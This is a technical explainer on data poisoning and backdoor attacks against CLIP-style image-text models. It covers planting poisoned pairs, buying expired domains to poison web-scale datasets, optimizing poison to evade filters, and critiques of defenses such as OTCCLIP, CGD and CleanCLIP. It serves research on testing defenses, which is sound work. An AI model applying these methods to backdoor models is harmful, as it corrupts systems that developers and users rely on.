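# Adaptive and clean-label attacks on defenses against multimodal data poisoning

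## How image-text models are poisoned and where defenses act

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data. The developer trains on them without noticing, and the finished model misbehaves in a situation the attacker chose. Models that learn from images and text together are easy targets because developers collect their training data from the web in quantities too large to check by hand. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but a defense that stops published attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

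### How CLIP learns from pairs

Most of this research concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public internet (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space. Training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. The developers first tried to make a model predict the words of each caption, but found that hard to scale, so they chose the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions.

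The finished model can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a banana", "a photo of a dog"), and the model assigns the image to the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between the vector of image $i$ and the vector of caption $j$. It is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the contrastive loss (also called InfoNCE) is

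$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption when picking one of the $N$ captions for image $i$. The right fraction is the probability that it gives to the true image when picking one of the $N$ images for caption $i$. The model also learns the temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

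For example, a batch might contain three pairs: a car photo with "a red car", a beach photo with "waves on a beach", and a banana photo with "a banana on a plate". Using invented numbers, if each image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other two, and $\tau$ is 0.1, each true caption gets probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+2e) \approx 0.79$, and the loss is $-\log 0.79 \approx 0.24$.

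Now an attacker swaps the banana photo for a photo of a particular dog and leaves the caption alone:

| | "a red car" | "waves on a beach" | "a banana on a plate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| car photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| beach photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dog photo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dog photo matches all three captions equally badly, so the caption labeled as its match gets probability 1/3 and a loss term of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The banana caption's column gives the same loss term. The batch loss rises to 0.53, and the planted pair accounts for about 70% of it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, most directly by raising the similarity between the dog photo and the banana caption. Raising that similarity from 0.1 to 0.3 brings the loss back to 0.24. The formula does not include whether a caption is true, so a false caption and a correct but difficult one can produce the same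 loss.

### Why a handful of bad pairs is enough

The dog photo with its banana caption is a *poisoned pair*, an image-caption pair that an attacker has placed in the training data to change what the model learns. It is also a *dirty-label pair*, since anyone who looks at it can see that the caption does not describe the image. With such pairs the attacker can go after one image or after all of them. In *targeted poisoning* the aim is that the model misreads one chosen image, here that one dog photo, as a banana, and the photo needs no special mark at test time. A *backdoor* works on any image. The attacker stamps the same small patch on many different photos and gives them all banana captions, and afterwards the model reads any photo with the patch as a banana. The patch is the *trigger*. (Words in a text can serve as one too.)

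In the toy batch, training can close the gap between the dog photo and the banana caption by moving the photo's vector toward the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's vector toward the photo's, which does not help the attacker. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the first study of these attacks on image-text models, addresses this by pairing the one image with many different captions that all mention the target. Moving all those captions is a bigger change than moving a single image, so training tends to move the image. Honest pairs probably also help the attacker, because real banana photos hold the banana captions in place.

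Little in the training data corrects the mistake, because no clean pair contains that dog photo. The patch case is similar. The stamped photos have only the patch in common, their captions have only the banana in common, and hardly any clean image carries the patch. The patch therefore predicts banana captions almost perfectly, and a model that uses it gets a lower loss. Carlini and Terzis add that models overfit their training examples, and that contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary classifiers do.

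### The first demonstration

The attacker in their study can insert a small number of pairs into the training set and has no say in how the victim trains or later uses the model. For a target image $x'$ and a set $C$ of captions that mention the target class, the planted pairs are

$$P_{\text{targeted}}=\{(x',c): c\in C\},\qquad P_{\text{backdoor}}=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c): c\in C\}$$

where $x_i\oplus b$ is an ordinary training image with the trigger $b$ on it. There is no optimization in this, and the study's contribution is the measurement.

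Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two collections of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (CC3M, 3 million pairs) and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. For targeted poisoning, they picked a random image and a random class from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. They then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to the training data and counted how many of 32 trained models assigned the image to that class. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in CC3M and 20% of the time with fifteen in the YFCC subset. Training made thirty passes over the data, so each poisoned pair appeared thirty times.

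Backdoors needed more poisoned images, but 300 stamped images, or 0.01% of CC3M, were enough for the attack to work on zero-shot classifiers 50% of the time. Earlier backdoors on ordinary supervised classifiers had needed around 1% of the training data. Pairs of images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images, so the patch largely determined an image's vector. None of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount of zero-shot accuracy, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

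In the experiment, the backdoor could work in the zero-shot classifier but fail in a simple classifier trained on the same image vectors. The original paper does not explain this difference, and it means that testing one use of the model does not show whether the backdoor works in the other. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as almost perfectly successful at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but the original experiment measured 50% success at that rate.

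Dataset size mattered less than one would guess. Carlini and Terzis held the number of stamped images at 300, varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and saw no real change in the backdoor's strength. With only 75 stamped images, the effect weakened at 2 and 3 million pairs. Larger models were easier to backdoor than small ones. Later work has found similar results. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP through the text side, found that success climbs quickly once there are enough planted pairs and then levels off, at about 35 pairs per image when the attack has a single target. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where 250 documents planted a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100 documents did not. A poisoning rate alone therefore describes an attack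 poorly, since a rate of 0.01% means 300 poisons in a dataset of 3 million pairs and 40,000 in one of 400 million.

### Getting pairs into real corpora

Poisoning works only if the attacker's image-text pairs end up in a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) shows that this can happen because of how the datasets are distributed. LAION-400M, a widely used collection of 400 million pairs, is a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address at download time therefore decides which image the user receives. Web domains often expire, and anyone can buy an expired one. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or of the similar COYO-700M cost about 60 US dollars a year.

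This attacker is weaker than the one in the 2021 study because they can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To make the model label a dog photo as a banana, the attacker has to find entries whose captions already mention bananas and serve the dog photo in place of the original images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the data. The resulting model classified 60% of the targeted images as the chosen class. The attack worked on 90% of targets when the goal was to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as unsafe. These rates come from ten target images each and a single training run, so they show that the attack still works when the dataset grows from 3 million to 400 million pairs, but they are only rough estimates of its success rate.

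They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets the downloader discard any image that has changed. This check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because websites resize and re-encode images. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes at all. Hashes also don't protect against a pair that was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it.

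Backdoors may arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues ran their detector on the unattacked CC3M dataset and found an accidental backdoor that was already present in a popular model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP.

### What counts as a clean label, and as success

The swapped dog photo and its caption form a dirty-label pair, even though nobody altered the caption, because the caption no longer describes the picture. A *clean-label pair* has a caption that correctly describes what a person sees in the image. In the banana case, the picture and caption both show a banana, and the harm comes from something else in the image, such as a trigger. Huang and colleagues define a clean-label backdoor on CLIP as one where the attacker adds the trigger to images whose captions already name the target and leaves the text unchanged. Readers of this literature can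 easily confuse an unaltered caption with a true one, but only a true caption gets past a reviewer who compares picture and text.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the patch is stamped on 1,000 test photos without bananas and the model reads 900 of them as bananas, the ASR is 90%. Targeted poisoning gives only one success or failure per target image, so the studies above had to average over many models or targets. *Clean accuracy* (CA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. It matters for judging both attacks and defenses, because an attack that wrecks CA is easy to notice and a defense can always bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned pairs, therefore expects a model trained on the remaining data to stay close in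 CA to one trained on clean data.

An ASR means little without its *threat model*, which specifies what attackers know, what they control and what resources they have. In *BadCLIP++*, a paper on a backdoor attack, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) consider both an attacker who only plants data and one who runs the pre-training and publishes the poisoned model. They report an ASR above 99.9% under nineteen defenses. Their poisoning rate is 0.3%, thirty times the rate at which the 2021 backdoor reached an ASR of 50%, and part of their method steers the training itself, which an attacker who only buys web domains to plant data cannot do.

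In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defense and optimizes against it. If the developer throws out pairs whose image and caption vectors disagree, the adaptive attacker builds banana pairs whose vectors agree. In a short review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) judge that existing defenses are largely heuristic and often fail under adaptive attackers. This is a general judgment of the literature rather than a test of any one method, but such failures are to be expected because every defense relies on poisons having some property, and an attacker who knows the property can try to make poisons without it.

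### Where a defense can act

A developer can intervene at four points between collecting the data and using the model.

| Where the defense acts | What the developer does | What the defense assumes about poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Drops suspicious pairs before training | They stand out from honest pairs |
| Changing pre-training | Trains on suspect data but controls which images learn from which captions, as RoCLIP and SafeCLIP do | The planted link breaks if training rematches or holds back doubtful pairs |
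| Cleaning by fine-tuning | Trains the poisoned model further on a small trusted dataset, as CleanCLIP does | Clean examples overwrite the backdoor |
| Checking inputs at test time | Screens each image as it arrives | A trigger makes the model's response to an image abnormal |

Filters use different signals to decide which examples stand out. One common signal is the *consistency score*, the cosine similarity between an image's vector and its caption's vector, which should be low for a dog photo with a banana caption. Huang and colleagues found that backdoored images lie in unusually sparse neighborhoods of the vector space, and that general-purpose outlier detectors pick them out well, often better than detectors built for backdoors in supervised classifiers. Their method can clean a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four GPUs. The finding holds for the attacks they tested, but an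 attacker could try to remove the sparseness.

Filters can also fail because an attack needs only a few poisoned pairs. If an attacker plants 100 pairs against a single image and a filter catches 95% of them, five remain. In the 2021 experiments, three were enough for a 40% chance of success.

Unlike filtering and altered pre-training, cleaning by fine-tuning works for someone who downloaded a finished model and never saw its training data. Checks at test time do too. The best known is STRIP, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as testing how consistent a prediction stays when the input is strongly disturbed. If other pictures are blended into an ordinary dog photo, the model soon stops recognizing a dog, but it may still classify a dog photo with a trigger patch as a banana. Such a check depends on a trigger, so it is of little use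 against targeted poisoning, where the model misclassifies an unaltered dog photo.

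## Building the attack that fits the defense

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows that testing a defense only on published attacks can greatly overstate how well it works. In its experiments, an attacker added 3% poisoned data to the training set of a linear classifier, and an automatic filter then removed the 5% of each class that looked most anomalous. The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried. New attacks designed to pass the filters raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on movie reviews.

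Such attacks are adaptive. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker constructs them after the defense is fully specified, and only the threat model limits them. So if the developers change the defense after the test, the old result no longer applies and the new version needs a new attack. The paper likens a final adaptive attack to a held-out test set.

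An attack can be called adaptive and still be too weak to test a defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied defenses against adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs altered slightly so that a finished model misreads them. Almost none of these defenses came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The researchers picked thirteen from leading conferences and got around every one. When they wrote to the developers, one team did not answer and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defense. Better attacks needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. The five steps below therefore give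 an order of work, and the second and third take the most thought.

### Step 1: state the threat model

A poisoning test has to settle what the attacker controls, which surrogate model they craft the poison on, how many pairs they can plant, and what they know about the defense. Control comes in roughly three levels:

| What the attacker controls | How they might get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The images behind captions that are already fixed | Buying expired web domains that a dataset links to | The 2023 study of web-scale datasets |
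| Whole image-caption pairs | Publishing pairs where a crawler will collect them | The 2021 attacks of Carlini and Terzis |
| The training itself | Training a model and publishing it with the backdoor inside | One of the two scenarios in *BadCLIP++* |

The attacker's level of control has to suit the defense. A data filter acts before training, so it makes no sense to test it against an attacker who runs the training and would just leave the filter out. Cleaning by fine-tuning should be tested against an attacker who controlled the training, because its users may have downloaded a finished model.

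Attackers who only plant pairs in the training data never see the victim's model, because it hasn't been trained yet. They craft the poison on a surrogate and hope it also works on the victim's model. The closer the surrogate is to that model, the harder the test of the defense. Some defenses also compute their scores with a public model, which the attacker can download too.

An attacker may know nothing about the defense, only its general method, or the method and all its settings, such as a filter's threshold. Koh and colleagues also gave their attacker the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. The tester should state the number of poisoned pairs as well as the rate.

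### Step 2: write the defense's assumption as a quantity

Koh and colleagues describe every filter in the same way. A score function $s_\beta$ gives each training example a number that is high when the example looks suspicious, and the filter keeps the example only if the number is below a threshold:

$$\text{keep }(x,y)\iff s_\beta(x,y)<\tau,\qquad \beta=B(\mathcal{D}\cup P)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean data, $P$ is the poison, and $\beta$ is what the filter first computes from the combined data, such as the average of each class. One of their five filters scores an example by its distance from the center of its class, another by its distance from its $k$-th nearest neighbor, and another by how badly a model trained on the combined data fits it.

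A consistency filter for CLIP has the same form. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the score of a pair is $s(x,c)=1-\cos(f(x),g(c))$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer drops the 10% of pairs with the lowest consistency, which puts the cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.2. The dog photo with the banana caption has similarity 0.1, so the filter drops it. To get through, the attacker needs a similarity slightly above 0.2. The cutoff is below the 0.3 of a typical honest pair because many honest web captions describe their pictures poorly and the developer needs to keep some of them.

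The formula also shows that the filter computes $\beta$ from data that include the poison, so an attacker can sometimes shift $\beta$. Koh and colleagues sort their filters by how easily this happens. A nearest-neighbor filter is easy to fool because a handful of poisons placed close together are each other's neighbors, so none of them looks isolated. A class center hardly moves when 3% of the data are poison, so an attacker facing a filter that measures distance from the center has to keep the poison within the permitted distance. Tests of the sparse-neighborhood detector of Huang and colleagues should therefore include poisons placed close together.

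Defenses that do not filter also rely on a measurable quantity, though it may take some work to find. A defense that gives each image a new caption depends on how well a banana caption competes with the other available captions. A test-time check like STRIP depends on how stable a prediction stays when the input is disturbed, and cleaning by fine-tuning depends on how much of the backdoor remains after the extra training. If the paper does not make the quantity clear, the code may. Tramèr and colleagues read both the paper and the code for every defense before they wrote a hypothesis about why it might fail.

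### Step 3: put the quantity into the attack's objective

The attacker now wants two things, a model that misbehaves and poison that the defense lets through. Adapted from Koh and colleagues to a backdoor, the problem is

$$\max_{P}\ \text{ASR}(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |P|\le m,\quad s_\beta(x,c)<\tau\ \text{ for every }(x,c)\in P$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs the attacker can plant and $\hat\theta$ is the model that the victim gets by training on $\mathcal{D}\cup P$. In practice it is often easier to turn the constraint into a penalty and minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evade}}$. The first term measures how far the attack is from working, the second how suspicious the poison looks to the defense, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary attack that ignores the defense. BadCLIP, the subject of the next section,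 has a term of this kind aimed at fine-tuning.

The attack is hard to compute because every change to the poison changes the trained model $\hat\theta$, so an exact solution would require retraining after each small adjustment. Koh and colleagues found three shortcuts for linear models. In one, the attacker first picks a model that has high test error but fits the training data well, then searches for poison that leads training to that model. Attacks on neural networks usually optimize against a surrogate instead, even though it does not exactly match the real training process.

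An evasion term can also weaken the attack. In the toy batch from the previous section, the mismatched pair's large loss pushed the model to link the dog photo to the banana caption. If an attacker optimizes the photo until a consistency filter accepts it, the pair's loss may become too small to create that link, and the model trains on the pair without learning the backdoor. Whether this happens depends on how closely the victim's encoders resemble the surrogate's, and it must be tested by experiment.

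Tramèr and colleagues give several pieces of advice that apply here with little change:

- The loss has to be a good stand-in for success. In many of the evaluations they examined, even a perfect optimizer would have produced a failed attack, because minimizing the chosen loss did not amount to beating the defense. They call a loss without this fault *consistent*.
- The attack should be as simple as possible. Theirs were simpler than the ones in the original papers, and they added a component only when the simpler version failed, which made it easier to see what had gone wrong.
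- If the whole defense is differentiable, the attack should go through the whole defense. If it is a pile of components, one or two of them often carry all the weight, and the attack can concentrate on those.
- Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, such as picking the single best caption from a list. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or use a method that needs only the model's outputs. For random steps, they can average over many draws.

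The poison must also pass the defense after the attacker turns it into real data. Koh and colleagues optimized word counts as if they could be fractions, then rounded them. The rounding pushed some poisons back over the filter's threshold until the researchers accounted for it in the constraint. Images have a similar problem because websites resize and re-encode them. A tester should therefore compute the defense's score on the finished files.

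### Step 4: confirm that the attack works with no defense present

A low ASR under a defense can mean that the defense works or that the attack would have failed anyway. To tell which, the tester trains a new model on the finished poison without the defense, keeping everything else unchanged. The surrogate cannot replace this new model, because poison that is very effective on the model used to craft it can have no effect on another.

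A second measurement costs almost nothing, which is the defense's own score for the poisons. Together the numbers narrow down what a result means:

| ASR without the defense | Score of the poisons | ASR with the defense | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Low | The attack is broken, and the test gives no information about the defense |
| High | Still suspicious | Low | The defense beat this attack, but the attack did not manage to evade it, so a better one might |
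| High | Acceptable | Low | The defense works for some reason other than its stated assumption, and the next attack should target that reason |
| High | Any | High | The defense fails under this threat model |

The third row is the most interesting for a defender. If poisons that look entirely normal to the filter still fail to plant a backdoor, the written explanation of the defense is incomplete, and nobody yet knows what an attacker would have to change.

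### Step 5: raise the strength until the attack succeeds or stops improving

Testing an attack at one setting shows how a defense performs only at that setting. Within the limits of the threat model, the tester can vary the number of planted pairs, the visibility of the trigger, the weight $\lambda$, and how closely the surrogate matches the victim. These choices can matter a great deal. In experiments on ordinary image classifiers, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, found that a well-known clean-label attack reached an ASR of 1.78% when they poisoned 10% of the target class and 95.44% when they poisoned 50%. If a tester had used only the lower rate, any defense would have appeared to stop the attack.

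Their results on larger networks show the same thing for model size. With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a simple patch attack failed on the two smaller vision transformers (ASR below 0.2%) but succeeded 97% of the time on the largest. With 10% poisoned, it succeeded on all three.

The attack has saturated when more strength no longer raises the ASR under the defense while the ASR without the defense stays high. A different optimizer is worth trying before accepting that result, because Tramèr and colleagues found several cases where a sound loss had failed only because the search method suited it badly. When there are several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best result that any attack achieved on each image and averaging those results. Averaging over attacks first would let weak attacks dilute the result of a strong one. For targeted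 poisoning, the equivalent is to take the best attack for each target.

### How published self-tests measure up

Most papers that propose a defense now include their own adaptive attack, usually in an appendix, and three recent papers show how these attacks can differ. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents OTCCLIP, which gives images new captions while CLIP trains. Zhu and colleagues protect an image classifier with a method called Trapping and Removing (TR). *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CGD, which also protects a classifier and uses a public CLIP model to find the poisoned data. TR and CGD don't protect CLIP itself, but their adaptive attacks follow the same logic.

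| Defense | What the adaptive attack goes after | ASR without the defense | ASR with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTCCLIP | The matching cost of the planted pair | Not reported | 0% on both datasets |
| TR | Three different parts of the defense | 99.99%, 99.84% and 80.84%, perhaps measured on the surrogate | 0%, 0.01% and 1.90% |
| CGD | Nothing directly; earlier attacks chosen for their stealth | 77.7% to 100% | 0.3% to 2.4% |

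**OTCCLIP.** Instead of comparing one vector per image with one per caption, Zhang and colleagues compare the parts. Each patch of the image and each word-piece of the caption has its own vector, and a table $C$ lists the cost of matching patch $u$ to word-piece $v$, which is 1 minus their similarity. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to spread the patches over the words:

$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}+\lambda H(T)$$

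$T_{uv}$ is the share of patch $u$ that goes to word-piece $v$, and the last term makes the problem quick to solve. During training, each image gets the lowest-cost caption from a pool of recent captions. A dog photo with a banana caption should therefore get a caption about a dog instead, so the planted link never forms.

The adaptive attack optimizes the trigger patch to lower $M$ between the stamped image and its poisoned caption. The reported ASR is 0% on MSCOCO and Visual Genome, two collections of captioned images. Zhang and colleagues do not report what the same poison does to a CLIP model trained without OTCCLIP. Their results for fixed, non-adaptive attacks with no defense show why that number is needed:

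| Fixed attack, no defense | MSCOCO | Visual Genome | CC1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 31.0% | 6.90% | 93.25% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 11.72% | 19.96% | 97.42% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 92.50% | 86.97% | 99.30% |

The adaptive attack uses a patch, so it most closely resembles the visible-patch attack, which hardly worked on Visual Genome even without the defense. An optimized patch might do much better than a fixed one, or worse. If it did about as well, the defense would have lowered its success rate by seven percentage points on Visual Genome and 31 on MSCOCO. Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive test on CC1M, a one-million-pair sample of CC3M where the plain patch succeeds 93% of the time.

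The loss is questionable too. Lowering the matching cost between the stamped image and its own caption is not enough to make the defense pair them, because the defense picks the caption with the lowest cost from a pool of 10,000. A stamped dog photo still looks like a dog, so a decent dog caption in the pool can still be picked even after the banana caption's cost has fallen a lot. A loss consistent with this selection rule would measure the gap between the costs of the best banana caption and the best rival. It would also have to account for matching costs that change throughout training, since the victim's encoders start from random weights.

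None of this shows that OTCCLIP is weak. It cut the faint-overlay attack's success rate from 92.5% to 0% on MSCOCO and from 99.3% to 0.3% on CC1M, and both comparisons include a control. The adaptive result adds very little to that evidence.

**TR.** Zhu and colleagues start from the observation that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns real objects. They attach a small shortcut branch to the classifier during training, steer the easily learned trigger into it, and throw the branch away at the end. For their adaptive attack they wrote this assumption down as a quantity and attacked it, much as steps 2 and 3 require. The attacker gives every poisoned image its own faint trigger $\delta_i$, chosen to keep a surrogate model $F_\theta$ unsure about the image, so that the poison becomes slow to learn:

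$$\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{x_i\in P}\max_{\delta_i}E\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss over the training set, and $E$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain. Two further attacks target other parts of the defense, one by keeping the shortcut branch from learning the poison and the other by making poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network.

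The 99.99% that fell to 0% may come from the surrogate model, which trained together with the triggers. If so, the drop is not the control that OTCCLIP lacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the optimized triggers working poorly on a newly trained model. Other details also suggest that the figure came from the surrogate. The attacked model had a clean accuracy of 88.23%, while ordinary backdoored models of the same design in the paper average 94.5%. The optimization ran for ten epochs (passes over the data), and the ordinary models trained for 200. For the attack on the shortcut, the paper reports the "before" figures separately for the main network and the shortcut branch, and an undefended classifier has no shortcut branch.

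If that reading is right, nobody has measured what this poison does to a fresh undefended model, and it might do almost nothing. However, in the attack on the shortcut, Zhu and colleagues saw that the newly trained network's shortcut still picked up the poisoned images early on, so the poison was probably not inert. One more training run would settle the question, which the paper leaves open.

CGD, a defense by Xu and colleagues, scores every training image twice. The first score is the probability that a public CLIP model gives the image's label. A low probability is suspicious, as it would be for a photo of a dog labeled "banana". The second score is the probability that the possibly poisoned classifier gives the same label when stopped early in training. An unusually high probability is suspicious here because triggers are easy to learn. CGD then trains the classifier to unlearn the images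 that either score flags.

Their adaptive attacker tries to evade each score. Against the early-training score, the attacker hides random parts of the trigger or fades it, so that the classifier learns it more slowly. Against CLIP's score, the attacker mixes the features of two classes in one image and labels it as a third. These attacks all reach attack success rates between 77.7% and 100% without the defense, and at most 2.4% with it.

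Both attacks come from earlier work, however, and neither optimizes against the scores that CGD computes. The feature-mixing attack had little chance of succeeding. CLIP may classify an image that is half dog and half cat as either animal, but it still won't classify it as a banana, and the score depends only on the probability of "banana". Xu and colleagues give the same explanation. The faded triggers are a better test. Some of those images escaped detection, but they carried so little of the trigger that unlearning the detected images was enough to remove the backdoor.

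An attack that fits CGD would include CLIP's probability for the planted label in its objective. The attacker would not need a surrogate for that part, because anyone can download the CLIP model that Xu and colleagues used. They tested CGD with a weakened CLIP by adding random noise to CLIP's outputs, and every ASR stayed at 5% or below even when CLIP's accuracy on a 100-class dataset fell to 11.6%. But random errors are much easier to defend against than errors an attacker has chosen. In another of their experiments, on a dataset of house numbers where CLIP classifies only 13.4% of images correctly, one ordinary attack kept an ASR of 100% despite the defense.

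### What carries over from defenses against adversarial inputs

Independent tests of a defense are harsher than tests by the people who proposed it. The ICML 2026 study CLIP-MAD found that six test-time defenses for CLIP failed under basic adaptive attacks. Those defenses deal with adversarial inputs, where the attacker alters the image shown to a clean model, so the result is not evidence against any poisoning defense. The lesson about testing still applies to poisoning defenses, and it matches what Tramèr and colleagues found for image classifiers six years earlier.

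Attacking a finished model takes much less computation than poisoning one, because the attacker can compute gradients through the actual target and try again within seconds. In poisoning, each realistic trial requires training a model, and the attacker cannot see the model they are trying to corrupt. This makes poisoning harder in practice and thorough tests of poisoning defenses rarer. A defense may therefore have gone unbroken for two years only because researchers lacked the computing time to test it thoroughly.

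### Is an attacker with full knowledge realistic?

A defender might reply that no real attacker has this much information. An attacker on the web does not know which filter a developer will run or what threshold it will use, so a test that assumes the attacker knows both could make a useful defense look worthless.

Koh and colleagues accept that a real attacker may know less than theirs did. They still assume the knowledge, on the principle that a system should be secure even against someone who has it. Some of it is also realistic. For example, an attacker who wants one particular dog photo misread already knows the test case, having chosen it, while the defender doesn't. Much of the rest is public, since researchers publish their defenses, usually with code, and developers build on well-known datasets and models.

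The attacker does not need to know every detail of the defense either. Koh and colleagues required each attack to work against all five filters, so the attacker did not have to guess which one the developer would choose. For the filters based on class centers, fitting the filter to clean data alone, without accounting for the poison's effect on it, weakened the attack only slightly.

The objection is strongest for the surrogate. If Zhu and colleagues are right that their optimized triggers do not survive a fresh training run, lacking the victim's model is a real obstacle, and a test that lets the attacker use it will overstate the danger from someone who only plants pairs. The sensible response is to test the defense twice, once against an attacker with full knowledge and once against an attacker with only the knowledge the stated threat model allows, and to report both results. A defense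 that passes both tests has a much stronger claim to being secure than one that passes only the limited-knowledge test, because the latter depends on the attacker not finding something out. The developer should know what that is and how hard it would be to keep secret.

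## Testing a fine-tuning defense: CleanCLIP against BadCLIP

*CleanCLIP* (2023), by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, introduced the best-known way to clean a poisoned CLIP model by fine-tuning. At CVPR 2024, Liang and colleagues presented BadCLIP, a backdoor attack designed to survive such cleaning. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) used the same name for an unrelated attack on prompt learning. CleanCLIP and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP make a good worked example because the attack directly targets the defense's assumption and has gaps that a tester should notice.

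### How CleanCLIP cleans a model

The user needs a poisoned model and a set of clean image-caption pairs. In the main experiments Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, about 3.3% of the original training data. They make an altered copy of every image in a batch, for example by changing its colors or rotating it, and an altered copy of every caption by changing some of its words. Then they continue training with two losses added together:

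$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss between images and captions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$ is a self-supervised loss, meaning that it needs no labels or captions to compare against. It has the same form as the contrastive loss but stays inside one modality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,\tilde u_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(u_i,\tilde u_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(w_i,\tilde w_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(w_i,\tilde w_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

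Here $u_i$ and $\tilde u_i$ are the vectors of image $i$ and its altered copy, and $w_i$ and $\tilde w_i$ are the corresponding vectors for caption $i$. The left term is small when each image is closer to its own altered copy than to the copies of other images. The right term is the equivalent for captions, and neither term compares an image with a caption.

Suppose the model has learned to associate a certain patch with "banana". Fine-tuning with $\mathcal{L}$ alone can leave this backdoor in place, because the clean pairs never show the patch and the model can match them all correctly without unlearning it. The self-supervised loss trains the image encoder to arrange images by their content, without using captions. Bansal and colleagues argue that this breaks a link that exists only between an image pattern and a text.

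They measured the trigger's effect on 500 photos by comparing each photo's vector with that of its stamped version, using a distance equal to 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The distance was 0.4 in a clean model (a similarity of 0.8) and 1.62 in a poisoned model (a similarity of about 0.2), so the trigger had erased most of what the encoder captured about the photo. After CleanCLIP, the distance was 0.57.

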